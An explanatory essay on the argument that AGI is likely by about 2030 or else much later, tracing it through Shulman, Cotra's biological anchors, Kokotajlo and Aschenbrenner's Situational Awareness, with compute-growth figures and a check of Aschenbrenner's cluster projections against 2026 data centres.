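# The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later: who has made it and on what grounds

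## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Since 2023, several writers on AI have argued that AGI is likely to arrive by about 2030, because the computing power, money and research talent going into AI are all growing very fast. They also argue that if AGI has not arrived by then, it becomes much less likely to arrive in each later year, because growth at that pace cannot continue.

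The claim is usually stated as a slogan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used "It's this decade or bust" as the heading of an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The newsletter TheSequence included the date in its title *2030 or Bust?* (2025). "Bust" overstates the claim, which does not require progress to stop in 2031. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), repeated the slogan but immediately clarified that he meant a "lower marginal probability per year".

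Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave an early version of the argument in 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner. Patel, Vladimir Nesov (*Slowdown After 2028*) and Benjamin Todd (*Will we have AGI by 2030?*) followed in 2025. Todd revised his article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in October 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how far computing power can grow, and forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project included the expected slowdown in their models.

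### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. An AI that met the definition above could join a company as a remote accountant, lawyer or programmer and do the job as well as a human colleague. 80,000 Hours asks for slightly more, a system that does almost all cognitive tasks *better* than humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets an arguably lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Aschenbrenner means an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allows that robotics might take longer. A lower standard makes the date earlier but does not change the structure of the argument, which needs only that AGI requires some unknown level of ability and that more computing and better methods bring AI closer to it.

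A floating-point operation, or **FLOP**, is a single calculation on numbers with decimals, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.15. **Training compute** is the total number of these operations used to train a model, the stage in which its internal settings adjust to examples. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, Aschenbrenner quotes an Epoch AI estimate of between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second without stopping would need about 80 million years to complete 2 × 10²⁵, a number within that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves or the speed at which they calculate.

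An **order of magnitude**, which Aschenbrenner abbreviates to OOM, is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. A threefold increase is about half an order of magnitude, because two threefold increases multiply to roughly ten. GPT-4 took between 3,000 and 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years earlier, in 2019. That is an increase of three and a half to four orders of magnitude.

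**Algorithmic progress** means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Its speed is harder to estimate than the growth of compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, or about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the capability of many models on a single scale, puts the rate at about 6× a year. Over four years, the lower rate would make a given stock of chips as useful as 81 times as many, and the higher rate as useful as almost 1,300 times as many.

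**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. 80,000 Hours multiplies yearly growth of 4× in training compute by 3× from better methods to get 12× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, splits the growth in compute into better chips and higher spending. It multiplies 1.5 for chips by 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. It adds that each factor is uncertain and the product more so. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines already converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute.

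### The argument in four steps

1. AI has grown more capable as developers have put more compute and more research effort into it.
2. Both inputs have grown far faster than the economy or chip technology.
3. Growth at that rate needs AI to take a rising share of the world's money, chips, electricity and technical talent, and a share has a ceiling.
4. The yearly probability of AGI, meaning the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, is therefore high now and falls once the shares stop rising.

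The link between compute and capability is empirical, and nobody has derived it from first principles. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so going from one unit of compute to ten raises capability about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying, and a developer who adds the same number of chips every year will see progress slow. The argument requires only that growth in compute slows, not that compute reaches an absolute limit.

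Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the regularity into an equation. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress itself depends on the compute that researchers have for experiments. Time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates since 2019, and from this they derive

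growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. As a check they took two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. Once each family had its own baseline on each test, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation, across some four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened a little at the top, and they do not treat the result as decisive.

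The time each quantity takes to grow tenfold best shows how unusual the present growth is. The first four rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, and the last two come from Aschenbrenner. Moore's law is the decades-long trend of steady improvement in computer chips.

| Quantity | Growth | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× a year | 1.4 years |
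| Cost of training | 3.5× a year | 1.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | 5.8 years |
| Moore's law in its heyday | 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade | 7 to 10 years |
| Economic output | 2% a year | about 116 years |

The growth factors for cost and performance per dollar multiply to about 5.2, close to the growth factor for training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly three quarters of the increase comes from developers spending more and a quarter from better performance per dollar. Spending cannot keep growing this fast, just as a household can raise its rent from 10% to 50% of its income only once. After that, its rent can grow only as fast as its income.

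AI's inputs work the same way. If AI's share of chip production rises from 5% to 50%, the supply of AI chips grows tenfold without any new factories, but that share can't rise tenfold again. 80,000 Hours calculates that at current sales AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as much would be at least 40%, and a hundred times as much would be impossible without a far larger grid. Growth may also slow well before any share nears its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it.

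How steep the fall is depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress would slow as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. One is the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, the progress came largely from the growth in compute and would slow as that growth slowed.

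Effective compute growing 12× a year rises tenfold in roughly 11 months. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5× a year. If algorithms still improved at 3× a year, the next tenfold rise in effective compute would take about 18 months, which is a slowdown but not a collapse. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, it would take a little over three years. The second part of the claim is much stronger if algorithmic progress slows too.

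### A claim about the shape of the odds

The argument is about the shape of a probability distribution, meaning how the chances of AGI arriving are spread over the coming years. It doesn't fix a date, and people with very different best guesses can accept the same shape.

Suppose that at the end of 2026, one hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in each year through 2030 and 3% a year after that. A more sceptical forecaster gives it 3% a year and then 1%. The first forecaster's figures imply a 34% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and reach 50% in 2039. The sceptic's imply 11% by the end of 2030 and reach 50% around 2087. These median dates are almost half a century apart, yet both forecasters expect the yearly probability to drop by about two thirds after 2030, and both would pick a year before 2031 as the single most likely one. The sceptic rejects the first part of the claim, that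 AGI is likely soon, but accepts the second, that the yearly probability falls after 2030.

Real forecasts are similarly spread out. Aschenbrenner grants that people can reasonably disagree about the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and asks them to agree only that the most likely year is late in this decade. Patel gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, which is after he expects the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply. Todd thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2035. All three reject what Todd describes as a natural and common assumption, that AGI is about as likely to arrive in the next five years as in the following five.

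The shape of the forecast depends on what AGI still requires. If it requires a single idea that might occur to someone at any time, there is no strong reason to expect the yearly odds to fall when data-centre construction slows. Patel's own candidate for the missing piece, learning on the job, could turn out to be such an idea. Todd answers that discoveries in AI are most likely while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. That seems right for most of the field's recent advances, but less clearly so for a rare conceptual one.

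### The exception

Most versions of the argument allow for one exception. AI that falls short of AGI might still earn enough money, or do enough of the AI research, to keep its own growth going past 2030.

The commercial route depends on revenue. Nesov writes in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI achieves a transformative commercial success by then. If it does, spending that looked impossible becomes an ordinary investment, and the limit on AI's share of money rises. This route has become more plausible since the first versions of the argument appeared. In its October 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI, the most advanced models, at around $100 billion and its growth at more than threefold a year. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, however, so revenue loosens the other limits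 only after a delay. Automation might shorten that delay by speeding up design and construction, though Epoch AI, which mentions this possibility, regards it as very speculative.

On the research route, AI replaces the human researchers who would otherwise be in short supply. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better and more numerous AI systems, and those systems speed up research again. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate, but this loop could make the rate itself rise as AI improves, at least until some other limit applies. They say nobody knows where that limit lies. Whitfill and colleagues rule the loop out by assumption, because in their model compute, not labour, limits research. Their finding that progress slows in step with compute therefore applies only if that assumption is true.

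The exception matters if 2031 arrives without AGI but AI revenue is still tripling every year and training compute is still growing 4× or 5× a year. The premise of the second part would then be false, and there would be no reason yet to expect the yearly probability of AGI to fall. Todd therefore gives a window instead of a single year. He expects that between 2028 and 2032 either progress will slow or AI will have begun to overcome the bottlenecks itself.

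## Carl Shulman, 2023: spreading the odds over orders of magnitude

Carl Shulman made the argument in a June 2023 interview with Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He was then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He first explained why the odds fall later, and gave the other part of the claim about forty minutes afterward.

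Shulman's case that AGI is likely soon starts from not knowing how much compute it needs, though biology sets rough limits. At the low end, he doubted that anyone could build AGI with the compute of a fruit fly living for a minute, or with a tiny fraction of an insect's brain. Calculators beat brains at arithmetic on far less compute, but only because arithmetic suits fast, reliable electronics. Evolution, which produced human intelligence by brute force, sets the high end. He found it implausible that engineers would need that much compute, because they can select for intelligence the whole time, avoid repeating the same fatal mutation a billion times, and keep most of what a network has learned instead of passing on only what fits in a little DNA each generation.

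He spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude between those limits. He said that in the 2000s he would have put weight on AGI needing 10²⁵, 10³⁰ or 10³⁵ operations. If the spread is even, AGI is as likely to need between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵, although the second range takes a billion times as much compute. The chance of AGI in a given year then depends on by how many orders of magnitude developers increase compute that year.

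By that measure the years since 2010 are exceptional. Shulman cited Epoch AI's data on machine learning since 1952, in which compute grew by 20 to 24 orders of magnitude. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, when researchers spent similar amounts on their experiments and got more compute for the money as chips improved. The rest came afterwards, at about four times the earlier pace. That ratio is correct, since 13 orders of magnitude in 58 years is 0.22 a year and 11 in 13 years is 0.85.

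Shulman expected the present scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance "over the next 10 years or so". About half of his credence therefore fell in that period, on the assumption that people will build AGI at some point. He did not itemise the half, but figures from elsewhere in the interview come close to it:

- **Spending.** Patel put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million, and Shulman thought a training run could reach $100 billion. That is about three orders of magnitude.
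- **Chips.** Performance per dollar that doubles every two years adds one and a half orders in a decade.
- **Algorithms.** Efficiency that doubles every year adds three.

The total is about seven and a half orders of magnitude. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes Ajeya Cotra's estimate that re-running evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which serves as the upper limit. The gap between the two is almost 16 orders of magnitude, so the total covers a little under half of it.

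Shulman expected the growth to slow later because much of it comes from redirecting existing resources to AI. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, provided less than 10% of the chipmaker TSMC's revenue in 2021, so existing factories could make over ten times as many AI chips by making fewer other chips. Physicists and computer scientists from other fields were also moving into AI. Once AI has absorbed these resources, Shulman said, researchers have to wait for "the slow grind of things like general economic growth". He called the redirection "a one-time thing", so he concentrated his credence in the next ten years compared with the rest of the century.

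Shulman had in mind the point at which AI speeds up AI research enough to start a feedback loop, for instance by making researchers 50% to 100% more productive. This comes somewhat earlier than AGI, and he considered full human-level AI to be "deep, deep into" that process.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AGI needs between zero and twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Developers increase effective compute by one order of magnitude a year for six years, then by a quarter of an order a year after spending levels off.

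| Year | Orders covered that year | Yearly probability of AGI | Chance that AGI has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 14.3% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4.8% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 9.1% | 79% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

Half of the probability falls in the first six years, and the other half is spread over the next 24. During the fast period the yearly probability rises from 8.3% to 14.3%, because each year without success leaves fewer possibilities. When growth slows, it drops to 4.2%. It then rises slowly for the same reason and returns to 14.3% only in year 24. The certainty in year 30 comes from assuming a hard upper limit, which nobody has in reality.

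The example also shows a weakness in the second part of the claim. A slowdown makes AGI much less likely in any one year, but it leads to a wait of decades only if the fast period fell well short of what AGI needs. If AGI needs seven orders of magnitude, one more than the fast period delivers, it arrives in year 10, only four years after the slowdown begins. If it needs nine, it arrives in year 18. If AGI hasn't arrived by year 6, the median wait is another 12 years, compared with three at the old pace.

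If AI fell one order of magnitude short of AGI, closing the gap might take less than four years, because AI that capable might earn enough to postpone the slowdown. Shulman imagined a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth close to $10 million a year. Its owners could pay ten times as much to have new chip factories built faster. He expected progress to stall only if AI had not come close to that level.

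The size of the drop also depends on the assumed slowdown. Shulman quoted a doubling every six months for budgets, every two years for chips and about every year for algorithms. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 11× a year, or one order of magnitude. If only budgets stopped growing, the rate would fall to 0.45 orders a year. The yearly probability would drop from 14.3% to 7.5%, and the last six orders would take 13 years instead of 24.

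Shulman's ten-year window ends around 2033. If developers covered his half of the orders of magnitude at a steady pace, the chance of AGI by the middle of 2030 would be about 35%, so his version supports "likely by the early 2030s" better than "likely by 2030". If today's systems fall short of AGI, then by the end of 2026 three and a half of the ten years have passed without it, and the even spread alone gives a 39% chance of AGI by mid-2033, down from 50%. Anyone who still puts the chance at half or more is relying on what AI can already do, which Shulman also counted as evidence.

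### Earlier versions

In the 1990s Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others expected AGI roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, and their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. *On AI and Compute* also estimated that the fast growth in compute would end in about two and a half years. Using Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, it calculated that AI training would pass the equivalent of 18 years of human thought, and even 300 years, before then.

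Cotra thought such comparisons left out the main cost. Running a program as capable as a brain may be cheap, but developers have to find the program first. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the cost of that search. TAI is transformative AI, which she defined by its effects: it would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. As she explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she used six biological comparisons, or anchors, which together span about 22 orders of magnitude:

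- The lifetime anchor, at about 10²⁴ FLOP, is what a human brain computes in 30 years, at 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Three neural network anchors run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. They assume a model roughly the size of a brain and differ in how long it must act before it learns whether it succeeded. That might take a moment, as when a model guesses the next word, or years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes.
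- The evolution anchor adds up the brain activity of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons.

Cotra then projected when developers could afford each amount. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* takes her best guess to be an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those figures imply an average yearly probability of about 1.2% up to 2036, 3.5% from then to 2050 and 1.8% for the rest of the century. The yearly probability in her forecast therefore does fall eventually, but around the middle of the century. She assumed that spending would reach 1% of economic output in about 2050 and stay there, and that progress in chips and algorithms would level off after 2060. She told Filan that lower ceilings would flatten the curve sooner, but she did not use this to single out the coming decade.

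The timing depends on how fast spending rises. Cotra assumed that, after an initial burst, it would double every two and a half years. If it doubled every year instead, she said, it would reach 1% of output around 2035, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would rise from 20% to 25%. Epoch AI's latest figure is that training costs grow 3.5× a year, which means they double every seven months. On that evidence, the slowdown in her model should come much closer to Shulman's date than to 2050.

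In a 2021 post, Daniel Kokotajlo disputed Cotra's probability distribution for compute requirements. He imagined a "Compute Fairy" who makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, so that developers can train models with 10³⁵ FLOP by 2020. He sketched five projects they might try, from a brain-sized game player to a simulated evolution, and put the chance that transformative AI would result at 90%, whereas Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Raising her figure to only 80%, by moving 30 percentage points from above 10³⁵ FLOP to below it in proportion to the probability already there, brings her median date forward from about 2050 to about 2040.

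The post does not mention a later slowdown, but a discussion beneath it comes close. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute were about 12 years away if recent growth continued, and about 75 years away at the older rate of eight orders in five decades. Kokotajlo agreed that the recent trend was "way too fast to be sustained". He expected the older rate plus a rise in spending, and thought that if AI needed up to eight more orders, it would probably arrive by 2030. These views could support the two-part claim, but he did not combine them to say that the yearly odds would later fall.

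When Aschenbrenner restates Shulman's argument in *Situational Awareness*, he cites an earlier chart by Matthew Barnett as a related picture "considering just compute and biological bounds". The claim that a slow slog follows is Aschenbrenner's own. Barnett was less confident about the near term. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* put his median for transformative AI 20 to 30 years away, with a long tail, partly because he expected regulation to cause substantial delays. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which builds on work by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, lets users enter their own assumptions about investment, chips, algorithms and compute requirements. It then calculates a probability for each year, so whether the odds fall later depends on the limits a user sets.

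### Whether an even spread is justified

The odds from an even spread depend on where its limits are set. Kokotajlo suggested that designers might take shortcuts and re-run evolution with a million times less compute, which would lower the upper limit from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵. The same seven and a half orders of magnitude of growth would then cover about three quarters of the remaining distance instead of half.

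Cotra's experience suggests that such choices especially affect near-term odds. When she weighted all six anchors equally, her median date barely moved, but the chances of transformative AI within five and ten years differed considerably from those in her final version. In that version, she had given less weight to cheap possibilities because someone would probably have tried them already. She argued that if $1 million were enough, transformative AI would very likely exist, but if it took $30 billion, the price could easily have put everyone off. Shulman made a similar adjustment in 2005, lowering his odds for the next five to ten years because he saw nothing close to AGI. People who expected AGI soon told Cotra that she trusted markets too much.

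Cotra's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2% under her conservative assumptions to 45% under her aggressive ones. She described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Even evolution might be too low a limit, if human intelligence was a lucky accident that doesn't happen on most planets. Patel raised a similar worry: octopuses and many mammals became fairly intelligent and then stopped, which might mean that the last step is very hard. Shulman replied that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. He cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei, and who found consistent patterns in how brains change with size. Humans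 have brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to train them. He thought other animals stopped because a bigger brain uses more energy and a long childhood doesn't help an animal that will probably die young. If the lucky step was an earlier one, such as the origin of cells or brains, engineers don't have to repeat it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method but still found it useful for setting limits, as he explained in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. That defence supports Shulman's use of biology, since he takes only the two ends of his range from it. It gives less support to the even spread between them, which puts half of the probability in a single decade.

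### Whether compute is the right quantity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that compute is a poor substitute for ideas. In *Bio Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes his challenge to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players, but with only the methods known in 2006. Researchers that year were just learning to train networks with many layers. In *Moore's Law*, Alexander also relays the complaint that evolution's compute is a poor guide to AI, because natural selection among worms is such a different way of searching from scientists' laboratory research.

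One of Kokotajlo's five projects was to simulate neurons and adjust the simulation until it behaved intelligently. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had managed this with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, when a comparable search would cost about $3 in computing. Kokotajlo answered that small brains are harder to imitate, neuron for neuron, because genes can specify each cell individually. Shah replied that even a task 100 times harder would cost only $300. His example is a problem for any forecast based on compute alone, because the compute was cheap but nobody knew how to use it.

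Shulman, like Todd, replied to this kind of objection by saying that ideas tend to follow compute. He added that larger models had repeatedly overcome what sceptics called fundamental limits, such as the Winograd schema, a test of whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. That record is good evidence for methods close to those already in use, but weaker evidence about an ability that no current method produces at any scale.

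A brain's compute is also not a reliable guide to what an AI of the same ability needs. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that developers can get more training data more easily than animals, which would have to live longer. An AI much smaller than a brain might therefore match it by training on more data. Shulman likewise told Patel that, by the rules developers use to balance model size against data, a brain of human size ought to have millions of years of education. This moves the middle of Cotra's range more than it moves Shulman's limits.

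The relationship between compute and ability could also change before the scale-up ends. After discussing his post with critics, Kokotajlo gave perhaps a 20% chance that the gains from scaling would level off within six orders of magnitude. In that case, developers could pass through the orders of magnitude on Shulman's schedule but gain much less from each than the even spread assumes.

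## Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024: "this decade or bust" and the trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had earlier worked for the philanthropic arm of the crypto exchange FTX, leaving before FTX collapsed. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI more capable than themselves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner disputes this, saying he shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had previously warned the company about gaps in its security.

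He also launched a hedge fund in 2024, named after the essays. The fund managed $1.5 billion when Goldman (2025) profiled him for Fortune, and it later peaked at $45 billion. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares and nearly collapsed when their prices fell suddenly in July 2026. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the build-out he predicts. Its losses are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they came from borrowing and short-term share prices.

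### The forecast for 2027

In the main text of the opening chapter, Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI by 2027. In the addendum, he argues that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later. This argument doesn't depend on the 2027 forecast.

Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He reaches the date by "counting the OOMs", the orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows. It grew by four and a half to six orders of magnitude from GPT-2, which he rates as roughly a preschooler in ability, to GPT-4, which he rates as roughly a smart high-school student. He reasons that if it grows by a similar amount over the next four years, models should make another jump of the same size, from high-school student to expert.

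Aschenbrenner expects training compute and better algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude a year. His best guess for the total gain by the end of 2027 is five orders of magnitude, within a range of three to six. That rate gives about five if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, but only four if it covers just the four years to the end of 2027. After a gain of five, a lab that needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

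The forecast also relies on what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work through a maths problem in steps instead of answering at once. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% as released and nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner expected more such gains to turn chatbots into something like remote workers, able to read a company's documents and then work alone for weeks. He thought that once AI could do AI research, millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

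### The addendum

Aschenbrenner used to doubt short timelines. Putting so much probability on one decade seemed to him like the familiar mistake of thinking one's own time is special, and since nobody knew what AGI would take, he preferred to spread the probability over many decades. He changed his mind once he spread it over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years, as Shulman does.

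He then counts about five orders of magnitude in four years and over ten in the 2020s, while Moore's law gives one to one and a half per decade. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because his ten include better algorithms and Moore's law covers only chips. Training compute alone grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or five per decade, which is still three to five times the pace of Moore's law.

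He expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s because three sources of growth are one-time gains.

The first is spending. Spending a million dollars on one model used to be outrageous, but he expects training systems that cost $100 billion or $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A trillion is six orders of magnitude more than a million, and he considers it close to the limit of what large companies can afford and of how much of the economy can go to training. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

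The second is chip specialisation. AI developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and chip designers then adapted those to the transformer. They also shortened the numbers that chips calculate with, from 64 bits in traditional supercomputing to 8 bits, because shorter numbers take less circuitry and memory. This can't go much further, since going from 64 bits to 8 takes three halvings and three more would leave a single bit. Aschenbrenner expects chips to be fully specialised for AI by about 2030, after which only the ordinary improvement of Moore's law would remain.

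The third is algorithmic progress. AI companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on research and hiring much of the world's technical talent, so they will find the easier improvements first. Once most of that talent works on AI, the research workforce can't keep multiplying. He doesn't expect a hard limit here, though he thinks unhobbling is probably finite. He says algorithmic progress accounts for most of the uncertainty in his projection for the 2030s.

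The pace of the slog therefore depends largely on algorithms. If they kept improving by half an order of magnitude a year, total growth would fall only from 1 order of magnitude a year to about 0.6, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that progress will be "multiples slower". He gives good reasons to expect algorithmic progress to slow but doesn't estimate by how much.

The addendum sets a looser deadline than the slogan. Aschenbrenner writes that if the scale-up doesn't produce AGI "in the next 5-10 years", it might be a long way out. Counted from June 2024, that window closes between mid-2029 and mid-2034. AGI could therefore miss the slogan's deadline at the end of 2030 and still arrive within the addendum's window.

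### The trillion-dollar cluster

The ceiling on spending comes from a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Aschenbrenner starts with the training system behind GPT-4 and assumes it grows tenfold every two years. He measures size in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, counts as two. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
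|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

These costs are for building the system. The $100 million often quoted for training GPT-4 is roughly the price of renting the chips for three months. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest systems for only three months, and developers also need it for experiments and failed runs. Aschenbrenner estimates the cost of GPT-4's system at $500 million in two ways. Renting 25,000 of the older A100 chips at $1 an hour for two to three years costs about that much. Building a system with 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each does too,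 if chips are half the cost and buildings, power and networking are the rest.

At those prices the 2030 system would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner gets to $1 trillion by assuming that computing becomes cheaper, but his figures are not quite consistent. A fivefold improvement over eight years is 22% a year. He writes 35%, which would lower the cost to about $450 billion. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips, the cost would fall to around $200 billion, but only if the rest of the system became cheaper just as fast, which is unlikely. He calls the numbers rough and says a trillion dollars might buy three times as much compute.

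Even so, the table shows why growth has to slow. Compute rises by four orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2030, and higher spending accounts for 3.3 of them. If the table continued to 2032, that year's cluster would need a billion H100-equivalents and 1,000 GW, about twice the electricity the United States produces. Nesov, who later made his own cost estimates, expects funding to become the limit somewhat earlier.

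Aschenbrenner spends much of the chapter arguing that the 2030 row itself is possible:

- **Money.** He expected AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US economic output. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4%. British investors, however, put about 40% of a year's output into railways between 1841 and 1850.
- **Power.** The gas fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough to generate almost 150 GW. Supplying a 100 GW system would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. Building the power stations would be harder and cost about $100 billion.
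- **Chips.** TSMC's most advanced factories could make enough processors for the system in one year if they made nothing else. Memory and packaging, the step that connects the processor to its memory, would run short first.

He also thought AGI would probably need only a $100 billion system, or less. The trillion-dollar system was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out harder than expected. His 2027 forecast therefore doesn't depend on anyone reaching the last row. In the addendum, he uses that row mainly to estimate where fast growth ends.

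### How the table compares with 2026

The 2026 row was accurate. In June 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's data on large data centres was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, at 946 MW. That figure covers only the computing equipment, so with cooling the site probably uses more than 1 GW. His estimate of 100 MW for 2024 was low, since a Google site in Nebraska reached 237 MW that August.

The 2028 row looks much too high. The largest site Epoch AI projects for that year is a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in May, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. Companies may still announce larger sites, but little time remains to build them.

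Aschenbrenner's table implies that power doubles about every seven months. Since mid-2024, the power of the largest site has actually doubled every ten months. If it continued at that rate from June 2026, the largest site would pass 10 GW in spring 2029 and 100 GW around the start of 2032. The projected sites imply an even slower doubling, every 18 months. Epoch AI separately puts the trillion-dollar cluster later, in 2035.

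Some companies do plan to get closer to 10 GW eventually. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's check of the essays against later events, lists Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, planned at 7.5 GW, and Stargate UAE, planned at 5 GW. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to reach only 1.676 GW by the start of 2028. Aschenbrenner did better on the source of the power, natural gas. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, and Dubach counts more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in development in the US.

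Power is an imperfect measure of a training system. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a 2 GW site in 2028 will hold more than two million H100-equivalents. Several companies may share a site, as Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and Musk's company do at Colossus 2, which leaves less of it for any one training run. A developer might also spread one run over many sites. Aschenbrenner called this a key uncertainty, because it is much easier to find 100 places with a little power than one with a lot.

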